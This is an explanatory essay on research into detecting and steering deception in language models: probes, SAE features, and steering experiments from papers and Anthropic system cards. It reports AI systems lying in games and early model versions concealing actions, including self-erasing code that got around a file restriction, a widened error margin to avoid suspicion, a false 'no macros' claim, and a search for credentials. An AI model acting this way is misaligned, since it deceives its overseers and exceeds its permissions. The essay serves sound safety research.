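Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested the reading claim on three small open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts honestly, and then falsely as part of a roleplay. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one model's lies could then detect another's, with an average AUC of 0.933. When the other model's lies came from a bluffing game instead of a roleplay, the average was 0.821.

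The prompts for lies were longer than the prompts for honest answers, so a probe could be detecting length rather than deception. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equalize the lengths. The probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, far worse than guessing. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3, so this drop doesn't prove that the original probe was detecting length. The abstract reports the 0.933 without mentioning the failure.

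A second control in the same paper tries to separate lying from being wrong. Nyoma fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another, the "naive liar", to give only wrong answers. The two copies were compared on residual rank, which measures how much of a prompt's activations lies outside their main directions:

- residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

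The singular values come from a matrix with one row of activations per token. In GPT-2 small, the average was 0.165 for the triggered lies and 0.077 for the naive liar. Nyoma calls this a "conflict signature" and attributes it to the model's knowledge of the truth.

That goes beyond what the test supports. The triggered prompts contain a trigger word that the naive liar's prompts lack, and residual rank tends to rise with length. A prompt of eight tokens or fewer would score 0 whatever the model was doing, because its matrix has at most eight nonzero singular values. A few extra tokens could therefore affect the score a lot in a short question, and the length control used a different model. The naive liar may also have known many of the right answers from its original training.

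Merrill and Srivastava studied deception that no prompt asks for. They put four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, into five situations that reward deception, such as bluffing at cards or selling a car with hidden defects. They stopped the written reasoning at various sentences, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted the deceptive endings. If one sentence raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment juncture.

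They then trained classifiers to recognize these junctures in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used the wording of the reasoning were almost useless, with an AUC of at most 0.544, while those that used the model's attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73. Earlier probes, including those that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025 to detect strategic deception, judged completed statements, which is probably an easier task. An AUC of 0.73 shows that the activations carry some information about deception across situations, but it is much too low to rule out deception.

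### Making an honest model lie

Nyoma also ran a sufficiency test with a steering vector equal to the average difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations on lies and on honest answers. Adding the vector to the activations on eight new questions removed the right word from all eight answers, but the answers weren't lies. The model answered "Harmony" to a question about Mercury and "Snowfall" to one about Everest. The missing words had made the steering seem to work every time, and catching that mistake in time was the test's most useful result.

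When Nyoma then counted only specific, plausible false answers, the count fell from eight out of eight to zero at every layer and strength. Adding the vector at moderate strength made the model say it wasn't sure. Subtracting it while the model was lying never made the model answer truthfully. The invented names suggest that the vector had captured the fictional setting of the roleplay, although a vector from the bluffing game did no better.

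From this, Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is "linearly readable but not linearly writable". There are three problems with putting it so broadly:

- The test was small. A method that worked on 30 percent of questions would still fail on all eight about 6 percent of the time.
- The paper says that the "same direction" gave the cross-model AUC of 0.93, but that probe worked on similarities to 48 prompts, and the steering vector was a difference of averages in one model. As with the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark compared, a good probe and a good steering vector can differ.
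- A similar direction did have some effect in the copies of GPT-2 with the trigger word. Projecting it out raised the number of right answers on triggered prompts from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs, and so did steering toward honesty.

The result refutes the claim that this vector is sufficient on these eight questions. As with refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, reading the outputs showed that an apparent success was incoherent text.

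### Stopping a model that lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features that an automatic labeling system had linked to deception. They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler* so that each model played the secret Fascist Leader at a moment when the other players demand to know its side. Lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two trials, and Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials.

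They first measured feature activations in Gemma 2, using public SAEs. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, while one labeled as secrecy was reliably active. For the first two features, this refutes the all-clear claim that the model is not lying when they are inactive. It also casts doubt on their labels.

The suppression test used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game about snails and slugs. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related features down to the minimum, but the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, which is a valuable control because it shows that the tool could suppress at least some outputs.

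They also turned the features up, and the model kept lying. This doesn't test sufficiency, which would require a situation in which the model normally told the truth. And if they suppressed the features one at a time, as their description suggests, the others could have compensated for the suppressed one.

The paper is subtitled "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", but its experiments show only that certain automatically labeled features from two public toolkits failed in one game. In the same paper, unlabeled SAE features did distinguish between responses to 149 insider-trading prompts, separating those that carried out the trade from those that refused. The most useful features were about things like securities regulation and trade-execution code. An illegal trade isn't a lie until the trader conceals it, so this result doesn't show that the tools can detect deception, either.

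The model lied in a game whose instructions were to play "ruthlessly" and treat winning as its only concern. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that if a prompt, training or surrounding software already supplies a goal that explains the deception, the behavior isn't evidence that the model has a further goal of its own. This holds even when an experiment has found the mechanism, because knowing which heads produce a lie doesn't show where the goal behind it came from.

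### Suppressing a sentence and suppressing a lie

Merrill and Srivastava came closer to finding components necessary for deception. At each commitment juncture, they had a deceptive sentence and an honest one that the same model had written from the same starting point. In a noising test, they ran the model on the deceptive sentence and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the honest sentence, to see whether the deception would be lost.

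They used the card game to select the heads, taking the smallest set that at least halved the typical probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. The sets had between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of the total. These sets lowered that probability by 45.5 to 75.4 percent on new card games and by 30.7 to 77.3 percent in the other four situations. Random sets of heads usually lowered it by less than 15 percent.

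These percentages measure the geometric mean of the token probabilities for one particular sentence, not how much the model lies. Halving this mean makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024), but the model could still tell the same lie in other words. The inserted activations came from a differently worded sentence, so they would tend to lower the original wording's probability whether or not the new sentence was honest.

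One of the controls partly addresses this. Merrill and Srivastava inserted activations from other deceptive sentences, and these did less damage than activations from the honest sentence. But the other deceptive sentences came from unrelated games, while the honest sentence came from the same point in the same game. A fairer comparison would use a second deceptive sentence from that same point.

Merrill and Srivastava measured actual deception in a separate steering experiment on one model, R1-Distill Qwen-7B. They chose 50 points at which the model was likely to deceive and steered the selected heads in the honest direction for the next 50 tokens. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent, with a drop in all five situations. They point out that the model could switch back to deception once the steering stopped, so longer steering might reduce deception further.

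According to the abstract, the heads "causally suppress deceptive commitment". The patching supports this for the chosen sentences. The behavioral evidence is that adding an honest direction, rather than removing a deceptive one, reduced deception by 11 points, leaving more than four fifths of it.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Developers have run similar experiments on their own models. The most detailed are in the system cards, or safety reports, of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of these experiments concern a model's awareness that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the results are misleading, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

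Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) tests 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten are SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four come from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token and counted harmful or dishonest actions in scenarios designed to tempt the model.

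| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the scenarios where the model's behavior changed, it normally refused to delete files that incriminated it. With a vector suppressed, it did some routine work and then deleted the files.

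Subtracting ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions on the 100 temptations. This is good evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The evidence is stronger for the chosen features than for the four contrast vectors, whose lengths Anthropic had not matched to those of the features.

This tests whether good behavior needs awareness, and for most prompts it did not. Even with the most effective vector, the model behaved well on more than 90 of the 100 prompts. The 8 or 9 percent also should not be taken as the model's true rate of misbehavior outside tests, because it is the highest result among 14 vectors, on artificial scenarios, at a strength the researchers tuned to get the largest effect without breaking the model.

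Anthropic gives further reasons for caution. A vector might combine awareness of a test with a tendency to act ethically, in which case subtracting it would remove both. The model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which may mean the steering had damaged its reasoning. The result also doesn't show that the model had been pretending to be good, since noticing a test could remind it of its principles.

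The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering, which few steering studies do. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four awareness features predicted which ones were misaligned only a little better than chance. This suggests that the features explain only a small part of the model's normal behavior.

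The effects were weaker in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports in its system card that suppressing awareness made misaligned behavior modestly more common in simulated conversations, but suppressing random features did the same to a lesser degree. In an evaluation of deception, a developer instructs the model to mislead a user subtly, in a way that would probably harm them. Suppressing several of the awareness vectors made the model do worse, mostly because it failed to tell users about the instruction. Suppressing others made it more honest, and suppressing random vectors sometimes changed the score just as much. Without the random vectors for comparison, a reader could easily have taken the worse scores as evidence that suppression had revealed hidden deception.

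Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, using three vectors. Suppressing them mainly made the model cooperate more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception toward users rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Other representations of being tested may have remained active, and the result can't rule out deception that doesn't depend on the model's awareness of being tested.

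### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

The same card describes two rare cases in which early versions of the model covered up something they had done. In one, the model got around a restriction on editing files by inserting code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to erase itself afterwards. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the code.

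In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. It accidentally saw the answer to its task in them, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. No concerning feature was active when it wrote the search that turned up the answer, which fits with the model having found it by accident.

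These are readings, and the card reports no steering on either transcript. In the second case, the model had already written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the features mainly confirm what a reader could see. They would be more informative if the model had written nothing.

In a third example, the model was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. It wrote nothing about being graded, but a second network, which Anthropic had trained to describe activations in words, produced phrases about fooling an automatic checker. Anthropic rightly warns that this method can invent details and states that it did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected the output.

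Anthropic also used such features to search training transcripts at scale. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in roughly the top 1 percent of a reference set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the feature was active for an innocent reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

This procedure can find deception, but it can't show that there is none, because nobody looks at the transcripts in which the features were inactive. Estimating how much it misses would require searching a random sample of unflagged transcripts for deception. Anthropic did avoid training the model directly on the features' activity, which could have taught the model to keep them inactive.

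The card's most instructive steering result concerns a feature labeled as unsafe and risky code. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, and the model continued its task by ordinary means. Strongly activating the feature also stopped the search, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate activation increased the bad behavior and stronger activation reduced it.

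Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong, so a small dose activates the idea of the action while a large dose triggers a refusal. On the transcript about credentials, the feature looks necessary but fails the sufficiency test. An experimenter who tried only a large positive dose might have concluded that the feature suppresses the behavior. A deception feature could work the same way, so testing it at one dose in one direction isn't enough.

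The card has stronger evidence for a causal role in destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, than in deception. Steering with vectors for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In transcripts without steering, the vectors for positive emotions were also more active than usual just before such actions. Neither cover-up case has this agreement between activation measurements and steering results.

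These results may not hold for later versions of a model. When Anthropic tried to explain how the model's behavior changed during post-training, the stage that turns a network trained on raw text into an assistant, it found that "the causal effects of individual features often changed." It also found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activity had shifted. A developer who shows that suppressing a feature stops deception in one version of a model therefore has to repeat the experiment on the next version, rather than just check that the feature is still active on the same texts.

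### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that seems to represent deception and tests it on two sets of 1,000 prompts. All the numbers here are invented. The model always picks its most probable next token, so its answers are not random.

| Experiment | Prompts | Lies before | Lies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the feature | ordinary questions | 5% | 60% |
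| Suppress the feature | questions that reward lying | 40% | 36% |

In the first experiment, the model gave 950 honest answers before the feature was activated and 600 lies after. At most 50 of those 600 were lies before, so activating the feature turned at least 550 of the 950 honest answers (58 percent) into lies. If the dose was within the normal range, the lies were coherent, and random vectors had a much smaller effect, the feature is sufficient for lying on most of these prompts.

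Suppressing the feature reduced the number of prompts on which the model lied from 400 to 360. But these totals don't show how many of the original lies depended on the feature. Perhaps 40 lies stopped and no new ones appeared, or perhaps 200 stopped and 160 appeared on prompts that the model had answered honestly. The probability of necessity is 10 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would show which is right.

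Backup routes, self-repair or a dormant pathway opened by steering could explain the gap between the two experiments.

In a safety argument, these results support the claim that activating this feature is one way to make the model lie, so the developer should watch for anything that strengthens it. They also support the claim that suppressing the feature cut lying by 4 percentage points on these prompts. They don't support the claim that the feature is the cause of the model's lying, or that suppressing it makes the model honest.

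To find out how well the feature would work as a monitor, the researcher has to measure its natural activity, because neither experiment shows this. Suppose the feature was active on 380 of the 400 original lies and 30 of the 600 honest answers. A monitor based on it would have caught 95 percent of the lies and raised false alarms on 5 percent of the honest answers, and the developer could report those figures for prompts of this kind. But inferring that the model is honest whenever the feature is inactive would be wrong for 20 of these lies, and the inference would have no support at all for other kinds of prompt or after further training.

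### Deception may have no single mechanism

Saying that a model deceives someone describes it as an agent with beliefs and aims, while saying that a head copies a name describes an algorithm. A forum post from 2025 argues that there is no reason to expect, in general, that each state in the first kind of description corresponds to some variable in the second. Researchers often assume that it does, as refusal seems to correspond to a direction. The post argues that anyone who wants to build a deception detector has to address this problem first.

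Deception might be built out of simpler states, each with its own representation. A model might use different mechanisms depending on how someone phrases a question. Or deception might arise from the computation as a whole. The post compares this last possibility with a chess program that can determine that one move is better than another by searching through possible moves. No single part of the algorithm contains that knowledge, so it would be a mistake to look for one that does.

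In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that this rejects useful results for being imperfect. Some states of this sort, such as refusal, do have useful representations. Even if deception has no compact description, showing that it happens in one half of the network would be progress. The commenter also suggested avoiding the problem by checking whether the model says something that conflicts with what it internally represents as true.

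The post's defenders answered that this approach may work for simple facts, such as which country Paris is in, but that it is much less clear whether it works for a judgment like "this safeguard is adequate". It would also miss a model that says whatever the listener wants to hear without representing it as either true or false. One defender conceded that the post may have been overconfident and that a probe trained on examples of a particular bad behavior might not need a general theory. But someone still has to label those examples, normally based on behavior.

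The concession seems right, and it shows that the objection affects some of the four claims more than others. A reading can be useful even if the feature is only one sign of deception among many. A sufficiency claim needs only one route to deception, so it can hold even if others exist. A necessity claim is more vulnerable, because suppressing a single feature may leave the other routes open, as the lies in *The Secret Agenda* illustrate. The all-clear claim is the most vulnerable, since it assumes that every kind of deception passes through the same place.

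The number of routes is partly an empirical question. The heads that Merrill and Srivastava selected on a card game also made deceptive sentences less likely in car sales and salary negotiations, which is some evidence of shared machinery, subject to the doubts about their control. The commenter hoped for something similar, a single direction that developers could monitor until more capable models or training pressure made it unreliable. The post's defenders replied that safety plans shouldn't depend on being lucky enough to have such a direction, and that even if the right features exist, researchers may not find them before models can carry out a serious deception.
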